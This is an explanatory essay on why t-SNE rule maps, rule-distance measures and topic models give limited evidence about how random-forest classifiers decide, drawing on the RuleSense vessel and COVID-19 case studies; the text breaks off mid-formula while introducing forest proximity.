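# Limits of t-SNE and topic modelling as evidence about a classifier's logic

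## How rules, maps and topic models are made

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam for an email, or trawling or anchoring for a stretch of a ship's track. Many classifiers have thousands of parts, too many to read one by one, so analysts who want to know how such a classifier decides often summarise the parts with general data-analysis tools. Two popular ones are t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which draws each item as a dot on a plane so that similar items tend to lie close together, and topic modelling, which finds a few recurring groups of terms in a collection of documents. Researchers developed both for other purposes. *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) presented t-SNE as a way to display data such as images of handwritten digits, and topic models were developed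 to find the subjects of texts. When an analyst applies these tools to a classifier, the dots may be its rules or its internal states, and the "documents" may be lists of conditions. Whether the result is evidence about the classifier's logic, meaning how the whole model turns inputs into predictions, depends on what data the analyst gave the tool and how the tool transformed it.

### From one tree to a forest

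*Interactive Visual Exploration of Rule-Based Model Logic* (Andrienko, Andrienko and Kathirgamanathan, 2026) defines a decision rule as having the form "IF conditions THEN outcome". Each condition restricts one feature, a measured property of the input, to a range of values. Such rules often come from decision trees. A decision tree puts an input through a series of tests, starting at the root and ending at a leaf, which holds a prediction.

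Take a tree that predicts whether somebody goes for a walk. The root tests whether more than 1 mm of rain has fallen. If so, the prediction is "stay in". If not, a further test compares the wind with 20 km/h: above that the prediction is again "stay in", otherwise "walk". The tree has three leaves and so yields three rules:

- IF rain > 1 mm THEN stay in
- IF rain ≤ 1 mm AND wind > 20 km/h THEN stay in
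- IF rain ≤ 1 mm AND wind ≤ 20 km/h THEN walk

*Interpreting Tree Ensembles with inTrees* (Deng, 2014) gives the general procedure, which starts at the root, adds the condition at each branch to a list, and writes out a rule on reaching a leaf. For a single tree this translation loses nothing, because every day satisfies the conditions of exactly one rule, and that rule's outcome is the tree's prediction.

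A random forest consists of many trees. The training algorithm gives each tree its own random sample of the data and, at each split, a random subset of the features to choose from. To classify an input, every tree makes its own prediction and the forest returns the majority class. Suppose that two more trees join the one above. One predicts "stay in" if the wind exceeds 30 km/h and "walk" otherwise; the other predicts "stay in" if the temperature is below 5 °C and "walk" otherwise. On two dry days the votes fall like this:

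| Dry day | Rain-and-wind tree | Wind tree | Temperature tree | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind 25 km/h, 15 °C | stay in | walk | walk | walk |
| Wind 25 km/h, 3 °C | stay in | walk | stay in | stay in |

The warm day satisfies the rule "IF rain ≤ 1 mm AND wind > 20 km/h THEN stay in", but the forest predicts a walk. The cold day satisfies the same rule, and the forest predicts staying in. At this wind speed the forest's decision depends on the temperature, yet no rule in the forest mentions both wind and temperature. The interaction arises only when the rules' votes are combined, so somebody who read each rule separately, or counted which conditions occur in the same rule, would miss it.

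Andrienko and colleagues extracted 9,939 distinct rules from a forest of 100 trees that recognises the movements of fishing vessels. Because the trees learn from different samples, such a set contains many near-duplicates, as well as rules that contradict one another, even when the forest is very accurate. Such contradictions are not necessarily faults in the forest, because it settles disagreements between trees by vote.

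Pooling the rules also loses information. A rule found in ten trees contributes ten votes but appears only once in a list without duplicates. The list also does not show how often a rule applies. Deng measures this as the rule's frequency, more often called its coverage, which is the share of data instances that satisfy its conditions. The rule's error is the share of those instances that it classifies wrongly. Deng also warns that the outcome attached to a rule from a forest may be unreliable, because it is based on only part of the training data, and suggests reassigning outcomes using all the training data. This can produce a better rule, but not quite the same one that votes in the forest.

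### Three things a picture might be about

A picture of a classifier might show the text of its rules, the geometry of the data, or the predictions of the whole model. These are easy to confuse because they tend to vary together in practice. The walking forest shows how they can vary separately.

The rule "IF wind ≤ 30 km/h THEN walk" can be rewritten as two rules that both predict a walk, one for wind up to 15 km/h and one for wind between 15 and 30. This adds a dot to a map of the rules and a line to a list of them, but the forest's prediction for every possible day does not change.

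The geometry of the data is the arrangement of the inputs, meaning which days resemble one another, which kinds of day are common and which never occur. This arrangement changes if the forest is used on a windy coast instead of in a sheltered valley. The rule about winds over 30 km/h, which hardly ever applied in the valley, applies every week on the coast. The rules and the forest's prediction for any given day stay the same.

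A forest's predictions can change even when the data and the list of distinct rules stay the same. If we add two more copies of the temperature tree, five trees vote, and three of them look only at temperature. Those three always form a majority, so the forest predicts a walk on a warm day even in a gale with heavy rain. The copies add no new rules or thresholds, so a map drawn from the list would be the same for both forests.

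A rule map is a projection in which each dot is a rule, and it needs a statement of what its positions, colours and sizes mean. In *Re-interpreting rules interpretability*, Adilova, Kamp and colleagues (2023) defined a distance between rules that such maps can use. It adds up the differences between the ranges that two rules allow for each feature, and deliberately ignores the rules' predictions. On their t-SNE map of a model with 109 rules, position was based on this distance, colour showed the class each rule predicts, and size showed the number of data instances to which the rule applies. Such a map does not show the model's combined output.

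### How t-SNE places the dots

t-SNE starts from the distances between all pairs of items, whether these are images, rules or internal states. Write $d_{ij}$ for the distance between items $i$ and $j$. The algorithm turns the distances from each item into a set of probabilities, here called input affinities:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-d_{ik}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

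The numerator is a bell curve centred on item $i$, with width $\sigma_i$, and the denominator makes the values add up to 1. Affinity falls quickly with distance. The numerator is about 0.61 for an item one width away, about 0.01 at three widths and almost zero at five. Beyond a certain distance, the algorithm therefore treats far and very far items the same.

Each item has a width of its own, and the user controls all the widths through one setting, the perplexity. For item $i$ it is defined by

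$$\text{Perp}(P_i) = 2^{H(P_i)}, \qquad H(P_i) = -\sum_j p_{j|i} \log_2 p_{j|i},$$

where $H$ is the Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. If an item divided its affinity equally among 30 others and gave none to the rest, the perplexity would be exactly 30, which is why van der Maaten and Hinton describe it as a smooth measure of the effective number of neighbours. The algorithm searches for the $\sigma_i$ that gives every item the perplexity that the user has asked for. In a crowded region a narrow curve is enough; in a sparse region the curve has to widen until it takes in enough items. An isolated item thus ends up with as many effective neighbours as one in the middle of a crowd, and much of the information about density drops out before any drawing begins.

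Opinions differ on how much the perplexity setting matters. Van der Maaten and Hinton found the performance of SNE, t-SNE's predecessor, fairly robust to changes in perplexity and gave 5 to 50 as typical values. The manual page for scikit-learn's *sklearn.manifold.TSNE*, a widely used Python implementation with a default of 30, gives the same range but says that different values can produce significantly different results.

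The affinity of $i$ for $j$ generally differs from that of $j$ for $i$, since the two items have different widths. t-SNE averages them and divides by the number of items $n$:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i} + p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

This guarantees that even an item far from everything else has some influence on the layout.

On the plane, each item $i$ has a position $y_i$. The algorithm computes output affinities from these positions with a different curve, the Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom:

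$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j \rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} (1 + \lVert y_k - y_l \rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

The change of curve addresses what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. Eleven points can all be the same distance apart in ten dimensions, but only three can on a plane. A plane also has far too little area at moderate distances from a point to hold all the items that lie moderately far from it in a space of many dimensions. In SNE, the many weak attractions between such items crushed the map towards its centre. The t-distribution has heavier tails than the bell curve used in SNE. For two dots three units apart, its numerator is 1/10, while the bell curve's would be about 1/8,000. Moderately dissimilar items can therefore sit well apart on the map with little penalty, which opens gaps between groups.

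It remains to choose positions that make the two sets of affinities agree. t-SNE measures their disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two probability distributions:

$$C = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

The factor $p_{ij}$ in front makes the cost lopsided. Placing two close neighbours far apart is expensive, because $p_{ij}$ is large and $q_{ij}$ small. Placing two dissimilar items side by side costs little, because $p_{ij}$ is close to zero. The algorithm lowers the cost by gradient descent, that is, by moving every dot a short way in the direction that reduces $C$ fastest and then repeating. The gradient is

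$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i} = 4 \sum_j (p_{ij} - q_{ij})(y_i - y_j)(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j \rVert^2)^{-1}$$

and one can picture it as a set of springs. Where the input affinity exceeds the output affinity, the spring draws two dots together; where it falls short, the spring pushes them apart.

Van der Maaten and Hinton started the descent with the dots placed at random very close to the origin, and ran it for 1,000 steps. For the first 50 steps they multiplied all the $p_{ij}$ by 4. This multiplication, which they called early exaggeration, makes natural clusters contract into tight, widely separated clumps with empty space to move around in. Current software often uses a larger factor, such as scikit-learn's default of 12.

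The function that t-SNE minimises has many local minima, layouts that no small movement of the dots can improve, and different starting positions can lead to different ones. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) note in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* that modern implementations benefit from an informative start. The usual choice is principal component analysis (PCA), which projects the data onto the directions in which they vary most. PCA is the default in scikit-learn, but it does not work with a ready-made table of distances, which is what a rule distance supplies. Anyone making a rule map with scikit-learn must therefore accept a random start or work out starting positions separately.

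Van der Maaten and Hinton thought it fairly harmless to run SNE several times and keep the best map, because visualisation serves to show structure in the data at hand. In a test of a trained model, by contrast, picking the best result would inflate the score. Keeping the best map is reasonable for browsing data, but harder to justify when the map is used as evidence for a claim about a classifier, because the claim may then depend on a layout that appeared in one run out of ten.

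The horizontal and vertical axes of a finished t-SNE map have no interpretation. The objective function depends only on distances between dots, so a rotated or reflected map is equally good. The algorithm does not use class labels either. In the original experiments, van der Maaten and Hinton used labels only to choose the colour or symbol of each dot, so the nearly perfect separation of ten digit classes in a map of 6,000 images was a finding about the images. Similarly, if a rule map computes positions from the rules' conditions and uses predicted classes only for colour, the predictions do not affect the positions. Mixed colours in such a map show that rules with similar conditions can predict different classes, but do not show that the forest confuses those classes.

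UMAP, the other common method of this kind, also pulls neighbours together and pushes all points apart. *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings* (Böhm, Berens and Kobak, 2020) showed that UMAP maps resemble t-SNE maps made with stronger attraction, which have more compact clusters and more white space between them than standard t-SNE maps.

### Putting a number on clustering

The silhouette score gives a figure for how well separated a set of clusters is. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, write it as

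$$S(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\{a(i), b(i)\}}$$

Here $a(i)$ is the average distance from item $i$ to the other members of its own cluster, and $b(i)$ is the smallest of the average distances from $i$ to the members of each other cluster. An item that is on average 2 units from the other members of its own cluster and 8 from the members of the nearest other cluster has a score of (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75. If the two distances are equal, the score is 0, and if they are swapped, it is −0.75. An item alone in its cluster scores 0 by convention, and the score of a whole grouping is the average over all items.

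The formula works with any distances and any grouping, so a silhouette score means little until its user states both. An analyst can compute it from positions on a map or from the distances used to make the map, and the two scores can differ greatly. Bergam and colleagues proved that a perfectly clustered t-SNE map can come from data with almost no cluster separation. The groups can be clusters that somebody picked out by eye or the classes that the rules predict. If somebody picked the clusters by eye on the same map used to compute the score, a high score mostly confirms the visual separation that led them to pick those clusters.

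### Documents, terms and topics

A topic model starts from a table that records how often each term occurs in each document. Here are four very short documents, two about football, one about the economy and one about both:

| Term | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 | Document 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| goal | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| referee | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| inflation | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| bank | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

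Two topics are enough to rebuild the whole table. The football topic contains "goal" with weight 2 and "referee" with weight 1, and the economic topic contains "inflation" and "bank" with weight 1 each. Document 1 is the football topic, document 2 is twice the football topic, document 3 is three times the economic topic, and document 4 is the sum of the two topics.

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) searches for such a decomposition automatically. Call the table $X$. NMF looks for a table $W$ of terms by topics and a table $H$ of topics by documents, both without negative entries, whose product comes as close as possible to $X$. In its most common form the objective is the sum of squared differences:

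$$\min_{W \geq 0,\; H \geq 0} \; \sum_{i,j} \bigl( X_{ij} - (WH)_{ij} \bigr)^2$$

Each column of $W$ is then a topic, which *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2014) describes as a "set of words found simultaneously in different documents", and $H$ holds the importance of each topic in each document. The result is readable because no entry can be negative. A topic therefore cannot subtract words that another has added, and two documents count as alike only because of words they share, not words they both lack.

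The entries of $X$ can be raw counts, but many analysts use tf-idf weights instead, which reduce the influence of terms that occur in most documents. *Fast Clustering and Topic Modeling Based on Rank-2 Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2015) points out that NMF accepts these weights because it does not model probabilities. For the same reason, a document's topic weights need not add up to 1. Their absolute size is partly a matter of convention, since doubling every term weight in the football topic and halving that topic's weight in each document gives the same product.

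Two properties of NMF matter when interpreting its topics. First, the analyst chooses the number of topics in advance, and NMF returns that many whether or not the documents contain that many themes. If the analyst chooses three for the table above, NMF will produce three, although two already reproduce every entry. Second, the objective is non-convex, like the cost in t-SNE. *Testing Hypotheses of Covariate Effects on Topics of Discourse* (2025) notes that finding the best factorisation is NP-hard in general. For large tables, software therefore usually starts with an initial guess and improves it step by step, and different guesses can lead to different topics.

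Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) is a probabilistic method closely related to NMF. It treats a topic as a probability distribution over terms and a document as a mixture of topics. The model first draws each document's topic proportions at random from a Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over sets of proportions that add up to 1). For each word, it then draws a topic according to those proportions and a term from that topic. Fitting LDA means working backwards from the observed words to the topics and proportions that probably produced them. Thomas Hofmann's earlier model, probabilistic latent semantic indexing, uses the same mixtures without the Dirichlet step, and *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization -- Provably* (2011) describes that model as equivalent to a non-negative factorisation after suitable rescaling.

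Applying topic modelling to a classifier requires something to serve as documents and terms. Andrienko and colleagues treat each rule as a short document and each of its conditions as a term. A topic is then a group of conditions that tend to occur in the same rules. The terms do not include the class that a rule predicts, and each rule counts as one document whether it covers two instances or two thousand.

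### From the picture to the classifier

People find it very hard to look at a scatter plot without seeing groups. De Bodt and colleagues attribute this to the Gestalt principles of perception, which describe how viewers assume that objects near one another are similar. They think researchers should use maps to generate hypotheses, then test those hypotheses by other means. However, *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that analysts across four research fields commonly interpret the distances between clusters in projections that do not preserve those distances.

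Inferring a classifier's logic from clusters of its rules, or from topics formed by their conditions, requires further assumptions. For a rule map, three things must be true. Rules that cluster on the plane must also be close in the original table of distances. Rules with similar conditions must apply to largely the same inputs, which depends on the data. And their votes must affect the forest's decision on those inputs, which depends on all the other trees.

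A topic needs similar support. It shows that certain conditions often appear in the same rule, which is a fact about the text of the rules. In the walking forest, wind and temperature decide the prediction on a dry day with a 25 km/h wind, yet they never appear in the same rule. Saying that a classifier reasons from certain conditions means that its predictions, for inputs one can name, would change if those conditions no longer held.

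## A map of a random forest's rules in which the classes mix

Andrienko and colleagues tested RuleSense, a method for examining the rules of a large classifier, on two random forests. It offers rule maps, filters, charts of the value ranges that rules use, searches for conflicting rules and a topic model of the conditions. Most of these tools need no data, because the authors wanted auditors to be able to judge whether a model's rules make sense without access to the underlying records. On the map of one forest, rules for different classes were mixed together, and the experts the authors consulted disagreed about what this meant.

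### Two forests and their rules

The first forest sorts segments of fishing vessels' tracks into four classes: forward movement, trawling, entering or leaving port, and anchoring. Of its nine features, four summarise the vessel's speed, three describe the shape of the track and two give the distance from the nearest port. According to the lecture slides *Does the Model Think as We Expect?* (Andrienko, Andrienko and Kathirgamanathan, 2025), the forest's 100 trees yield 9,939 distinct rules with 56,838 conditions, an average of about 5.7 per rule. The forest classified 99.33% of 4,798 labelled segments correctly.

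The accuracy figure of 99.33% may be too high, because it may include segments that the forest was trained on. *A Hybrid Human-Centric approach to combining Rule-based and Attribute based Explanations*, by Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and Andrienko, describes what appears to be the same forest, with the same numbers of trees and rules, and gives an accuracy of 97.33% on a quarter of the data held back from training. A quarter of the 4,798 segments is about 1,200. If the forest misclassified 32 of those and none of the others, its accuracy would be 97.33% on the held-out data and 99.33% on all 4,798. The paper does not confirm this explanation, but the numbers are consistent with it.

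The second forest predicts the level of COVID-19 incidence, from 1 to 4, in 52 Spanish provinces between April 2020 and May 2021. Its features are the incidence levels from six to two weeks earlier, population mobility in each of the six preceding weeks, and the number of days since the pandemic began. It classified 91.45% of 468 labelled instances correctly. Removing contradictory and subsumed rules reduced the 7,173 rules extracted from the forest to 4,097.

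One rule subsumes another if its conditions are more general and both rules predict the same class. In the walking forest described earlier, "IF wind ≤ 30 km/h THEN walk" subsumes "IF rain ≤ 1 mm AND wind ≤ 20 km/h THEN walk", because every day that satisfies the longer rule also satisfies the shorter one. Two rules contradict each other if one is more general than the other but they predict different classes. If another tree contained "IF rain > 1 mm AND wind ≤ 5 km/h THEN walk", that rule would contradict "IF rain > 1 mm THEN stay in".

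A subsumed rule still carries a vote in a forest, even if it looks redundant in a list. On a dry, calm day at 3 °C, two trees of the walking forest vote for a walk and the temperature tree votes for staying in. If we delete the subsumed rule, the rain-and-wind tree has no rule for that day and the vote is tied. E4, one of the experts in the study, warned of this kind of effect, but it was very small in the vessel forest. When the authors removed 113 contradictory and 311 subsumed rules, accuracy rose from 99.33% to 99.35%, a difference of one segment. They still advise against removing rules without labelled data to check the result.

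### How the experts read the vessel map

Four machine-learning experts, labelled E1 to E4, assessed the vessel analysis. None had used interactive graphics to explore a model before. They worked from an illustrated slide deck and a set of questions, and E1 also gave a three-hour interview.

E1, a mathematician and industrial consultant, and E3, a machine-learning researcher, thought the map showed how consistent the descriptions of the classes were. E1 trusted the model more after seeing that rules for related classes, such as anchoring and leaving port, were close together. E3 found the mixed areas particularly useful for working out why the forest confuses certain classes. E4, a researcher and data scientist, thought the map was too complex to show a clear structure. E4 saw a lot of class mixing and suspected that either the distance between rules does not always capture the differences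 between classes or the forest relies on contradictory logic for similar data.

E1's observation is weaker evidence than it may seem. Vessels are slow and close to land both when they anchor and when they manoeuvre in port, so rules for these two classes will tend to have similar conditions whether the forest tells the classes apart perfectly or often confuses them.

### Mixing in an accurate forest

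With an accuracy of 99.33%, the forest misclassified 32 of 4,798 segments. If the forest rarely confuses classes, confusion cannot be the main reason why rules mix across a map of about 9,000 dots. E3's interpretation could still be right about the 32 errors. One rule from each of the 100 trees votes on each segment. To test this interpretation, an analyst could check whether the rules that voted on the misclassified segments lie in mixed areas more often than the rules that voted on the other segments.

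E4's suspicion of contradictory logic is harder to dismiss, because a forest can be accurate even when its trees disagree a lot. If 51 of the 100 trees were right on each segment, the forest would make no errors even though 49% of its votes were wrong. The count of 113 contradictory rules, about 1% of the list, does not measure this disagreement. The search finds a conflict only where one rule's conditions lie entirely inside another's, so it misses rules that partly overlap and predict different classes. The share of trees that vote for the winning class on each segment would be a better measure, but the paper does not report it.

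Classes can also mix where no trees disagree. Two rules from the same tree may differ only in that one applies to winds up to 20 km/h and the other to winds above 20 km/h. They predict different classes, but no day satisfies both. A rule map may show them as neighbouring dots in different colours simply because a boundary between the two classes runs between them. Whether they appear as neighbours depends first on the rule distance, the other suspected cause in E4.

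### How the rule distance works

RuleSense uses the distance that Adilova and colleagues defined. Suppose that the first rule allows feature $f$ to lie between a lower bound $l_{1f}$ and an upper bound $u_{1f}$, and that the second rule allows it to lie between $l_{2f}$ and $u_{2f}$. The distance between the rules is

$$d(R_1, R_2) = \sum_f \frac{|l_{1f} - l_{2f}| + |u_{1f} - u_{2f}|}{2 r_f}$$

where $r_f$ is the full range of the feature, from the smallest to the largest value that may occur in practice. If a rule has no condition on a feature, the formula treats it as allowing the full range. It ignores the predicted classes, as noted earlier.

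The table gives invented examples, with every feature rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The two rules in the first row are siblings, meaning they come from the two branches of one split, and they share all their other conditions.

| First rule | Second rule | Predictions | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| speed from 0 to 0.2 | speed from 0.2 to 0.4 | anchoring, trawling | 0.2 |
| speed at most 0.2 | port distance at most 0.1 | both anchoring | 0.85 |
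| speed at most 0.2 | speed at most 0.21 | both anchoring | 0.005 |

In the first row, both bounds differ by 0.2, so half the sum of the differences is 0.2. In the second row, the first rule doesn't restrict port distance and the second doesn't restrict speed. The upper bounds for speed are 0.2 and 1, which contributes 0.8/2 = 0.4, and those for port distance are 1 and 0.1, which contributes 0.9/2 = 0.45. The total is 0.85.

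If anchored vessels are slow and usually close to a port, the two rules in the second row apply to mostly the same segments and make the same prediction. Yet the distance between them is more than four times the distance between the sibling rules, which never apply to the same segment and make different predictions. The distance measure compares only the text of the rules, not the inputs that satisfy them.

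The vessel forest is likely to contain many pairs like the one in the second row. Four of its features summarise speed, and a slow vessel tends to have low values on all of them. Because the training algorithm considers a random selection of features at each split, one tree may identify slow vessels by their median speed and another by their lower quartile. A rule that requires the median to be at most 0.1 is 0.9 away from a rule that sets the same limit on the lower quartile, even if the two apply to almost the same vessels.

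Dividing by the full range also makes the distance sensitive to extreme values. If two rules have upper limits for speed of 3 and 9 km/h, and the recorded speeds run from 0 to 15 km/h, this difference adds 0.2 to the distance. A single recording of 60 km/h would reduce that to 0.05. *RuleExplorer* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem when comparing rules by expressing each bound as a quantile, the share of the data that lies below it. Andrienko and colleagues took logarithms of the most skewed features, which should reduce the effect.

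Adilova and colleagues designed the distance to find similar rules that could be merged, so its failure to separate the classes is not a fault. Their algorithm merges only rules whose predictions agree. They add that it can help to find similar rules with conflicting predictions. If the distance included the predicted class, it would push the classes apart on the map of any model, and an analyst would learn nothing from their separation.

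### Why sibling leaves predict different classes

Some class mixing follows from how trees grow. The algorithm often grows each tree in a forest to purity, splitting until every leaf contains training examples of only one class. When a split in such a tree produces two leaves, they must predict different classes. If they predicted the same class, all the examples that reached the split would belong to that class, and the algorithm would have made a leaf there instead of splitting.

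Every tree with at least one split contains such a pair, because the sibling of a leaf at the tree's maximum depth must also be a leaf. If the sibling split again, it would lead to deeper leaves.

The distance between two sibling leaves is simple to calculate, because their rules differ only in the last split. Suppose that the earlier conditions allow a feature to lie between $a$ and $b$, again on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the last split divides this interval at $t$. One rule then allows values from $a$ to $t$ and the other from $t$ to $b$, so the distance is

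$$\frac{(t - a) + (b - t)}{2} = \frac{b - a}{2}$$

This is half the width of the interval, wherever the split falls. It is at most 0.5, and it becomes small when earlier splits have already narrowed the interval. A tree grown to purity thus always produces some pairs of rules with similar conditions and different predictions, even if it classifies every input correctly.

Adilova and colleagues found the same pattern in credit data. They trained a forest of 50 trees to predict whether applicants for a home equity loan were a good or a bad risk, and built a set of 384 rules to imitate it. On a t-SNE map of these rules, dots for the two outcomes tended to lie very close together. In one cluster they selected, the rules with a negative outcome differed from the closest positive ones in a single condition. They took this as a sign of nearby boundaries and used it to look for small changes that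 would turn a rejection into an acceptance, such as a slightly higher percentage of instalment trades.

They then merged similar rules to get simpler descriptions of the model. This separated the two colours more clearly on the map but made the descriptions less accurate. A version with 313 rules agreed with the original rule set on 95% of the cases. A version with 158 rules separated the colours further but agreed on only 73%.

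The argument about siblings may not hold if the algorithm stops early, for example at a maximum depth, because both leaves can then contain a mixture of classes and predict the same one. Andrienko and colleagues do not say when their trees stopped growing, but the arithmetic above suggests that the forest made no errors on its training data, which would be consistent with trees grown to purity. The argument also guarantees only one pair per tree. Each vessel tree has about 100 leaves, so it could contain from one pair to about 50.

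Rules from other trees can also hide the effect. Near-duplicates from different trees, like the pair in the last row of the table, usually predict the same class. If a rule has 40 near-duplicates at a distance of about 0.01 and a sibling at 0.2, t-SNE at a perplexity of 30 would use a narrow bell curve for that rule. The sibling would lie so many widths away that its affinity would be practically zero, and t-SNE would do almost nothing to keep the two together. If a rule has no near-duplicates, its sibling may be its closest neighbour, so mixing caused by siblings should be most visible among unusual rules.

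Cleaning the list also changes how much the classes mix. Removing subsumed rules increases mixing because it takes away neighbours of the same class, while removing contradictory rules reduces mixing because it takes away neighbours of other classes. Cleaning removed only 4% of the vessel rules but 43% of the COVID-19 rules, and the paper does not report how many of these were contradictory.

An analyst would therefore have to measure how much of the mixing on the vessel map comes from siblings, because it cannot be deduced by logic alone. For each rule, the analyst could find its closest neighbours in the table of distances and count how many predict another class, then repeat the count without siblings to see how much they contribute. Andrienko and colleagues do not give such a count, so the sibling argument explains why some mixing is bound to occur but not why E4 saw so much of it.

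### From the distances to the plane

The projection may add to the mixing or hide some of it. All the experts warned against reading too much into the displays. E3 and E4 warned that dimensionality reduction and topic modelling introduce their own biases, so users should be careful when drawing conclusions from a rule's position or a group of conditions.

It is difficult to judge how far this warning applies to the vessel map. Adilova and colleagues used t-SNE for their maps in 2023, but the main text of the 2026 paper on RuleSense does not name a projection method. Its figures include maps of the COVID-19 rules but none of the vessel rules. The 2025 slides by Andrienko and colleagues include a projection of rules by the similarity of their conditions, but they do not name the method either. They mention UMAP only as an example of a method for a different map, based on topic weights. The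 RuleSense paper refers readers to supplementary materials for the experts' full responses, but the university repository that hosts the manuscript does not list these materials.

The RuleSense maps may well come from t-SNE, though this is an inference from the authors' earlier work. Without the method, its settings and its starting positions, nobody else can redraw the vessel map to check whether the mixed areas stay mixed. The table of distances would settle part of the question, because if two neighbouring dots of different colours are also close in the table, the projection did not create their closeness.

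### Does the COVID-19 forest treat mobility as secondary?

In the COVID-19 study, Andrienko and colleagues drew a conclusion from a map in which the classes mix. Their main map placed rules for incidence levels 1 and 4 in fairly distinct clusters, with levels 2 and 3 more mixed. They then drew a second map, calculating distances from only the rules' conditions on mobility, and selected three clusters with different mobility patterns. One contained rules that required high mobility in the week before the prediction. Each cluster contained rules for several incidence levels. They concluded that mobility does not strongly determine the prediction by itself but provides context whose effect depends on the stage of the pandemic. Elsewhere they describe mobility as secondary to recent incidence.

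The first part of this conclusion follows from the map, at least for the rules in those clusters. The claim that mobility is secondary does not. Imagine a model with just four rules:

| Recent incidence | Mobility | Predicted level |
|---|---|---|
| low | low | 1 |
| low | high | 2 |
| high | low | 3 |
| high | high | 4 |

In this model, a change in mobility always changes the predicted level. But on a map based only on mobility, the rules for levels 1 and 3 would coincide, as would those for levels 2 and 4, so both clusters would be mixed. A map based only on incidence would also be mixed, with level 1 beside 2 and level 3 beside 4, so the same reasoning would make incidence secondary too. The natural comparison for the mobility map is therefore an incidence map, which the paper does not include.

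Some of their own results resemble this example. In a cluster of level 4 rules that mostly concern the period from August 2020, high recent incidence occurs together with high mobility. Rules that predict level 2 in the same period often require lower mobility. When they looked only at the 784 rules without a date condition, the mobility conditions showed more distinct patterns, especially for level 2. They took this as a sign that mobility has a "non-negligible role" in determining trends.

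The number of rules that use mobility does not show whether it is important either. Of the 4,097 rules, 22 have conditions on all six weeks of mobility, 101 have none, and most of the others use only one or two weeks. More than 97% of the rules thus use mobility at least once, but six of the forest's twelve features concern mobility, and the algorithm can use only the features it is offered at each split. If it is offered three at a time, a common setting for twelve features, then on average one split in eleven has only mobility features to choose from.

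In the vessel forest, Kathirgamanathan and colleagues compared how often features occur in rules with their SHAP values, which measure how much each feature contributes to a prediction. Some features were common in the rules but had little influence on the predictions. For instance, the minimum distance from a port appeared in many rules for forward movement but had a low SHAP value for that class. They suggest that such conditions help narrow down the candidates but are not central to the classification.

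If a rule restricts mobility in only one week, its position on the mobility map depends on which week that is and what range the rule allows, because the distance treats the other five weeks as unrestricted. The 101 rules without mobility conditions are at a distance of zero from one another, however much their incidence conditions differ. Clusters on such a map may partly reflect which week the trees happened to split on.

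The study's fifth expert, E5, was an epidemiologist who knew the course of the pandemic in Spain well. In a 90-minute online session, E5 agreed that the history of the disease was a better predictor than mobility within a province, which had mattered most during the first strict lockdown. This supports the study's conclusion but also limits it, because the study excluded data from before April 2020 on account of the first wave's strict lockdown and high incidence. E5 thought mobility probably had little influence in the model because the data left out travel between regions. E5 also noticed that the forest treated each week's incidence as a separate fact and did not capture whether incidence was rising or falling.

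Mobility may well be less important than incidence in this forest. E5's knowledge of the pandemic supports this better than the mixed clusters do, though E5 was partly judging the model by how the epidemic had behaved. A more direct test would be to alter only the mobility values of the 468 labelled instances and count how many predictions change.

### Dots without coverage or votes

Andrienko and colleagues chose to count rules rather than the instances that satisfy them. They argue that the number of instances a rule covers depends on the particular data set, and that weighting rules by it may hide implausible rules that affect few instances now but could cause harm later. This is a good reason to count rules when looking for suspicious ones, but counting them is less helpful for learning how the forest usually decides, because rarely used rules then count as much as common ones.

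The authors' editing of the vessel rules shows that some of them matter little. Seven rules predicted trawling at a minimum speed of 9.95 km/h or more, which is unusually fast for trawling. They applied to between two and six segments and were mostly wrong. Another 353 rules predicted that a vessel was entering or leaving port without setting a limit on its minimum distance from port. Deleting all 353 turned one correct classification into an error, and the authors suspect that this segment, recorded about 3.7 km from the nearest port, was mislabelled. They deleted 1,036 rules in all, and accuracy was 99.33% both before and after. Those rules would have made up more than a tenth of the dots on a map that didn't show coverage.

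An analyst can show coverage without hiding rare rules. Adilova and colleagues did so by varying the size of the dots. *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* (2025) uses the width of a column in a chart of rules to show how many classifications the forest made with them. Li and colleagues display each rule's coverage beside its confidence and an anomaly score, and deliberately keep unusual rules in view. One of the bank experts they consulted said that such rules often cover only a few samples, which may be problematic and deserve a closer look.

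Votes are harder to add to a map. E4 objected that RuleSense treats rules in isolation and does not fully capture how the forest combines them. The 100 rules that vote on a segment may be scattered across the map, because different trees may classify the same segment by speed, port distance or the shape of the track, and such rules are far apart under the rule distance. An area where anchoring and trawling rules mix may therefore contain only a few of the rules that vote on any given segment. To see how the forest reached a decision, an analyst would have to pick a segment and highlight all 100 of its rules.

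## Random-forest proximity plots in which the classes separate by construction

On the vessel map, the classes mixed even though the forest was accurate. The random-forest proximity plot, an older method, can mislead in the opposite direction by showing well-separated classes for a forest that predicts poorly. Its dots are data points instead of rules, and the distances between them come from the trees. It therefore avoids the main weakness of the rule distance, which does not account for which inputs satisfy a rule. The misleading separation comes from how the trees use the labels of their training data.

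### Forest proximity

Leo Breiman, who introduced random forests, defined the proximity of two data points as the share of trees in which they fall in the same leaf. For points $i$ and $j$ in a forest of $T$ trees,

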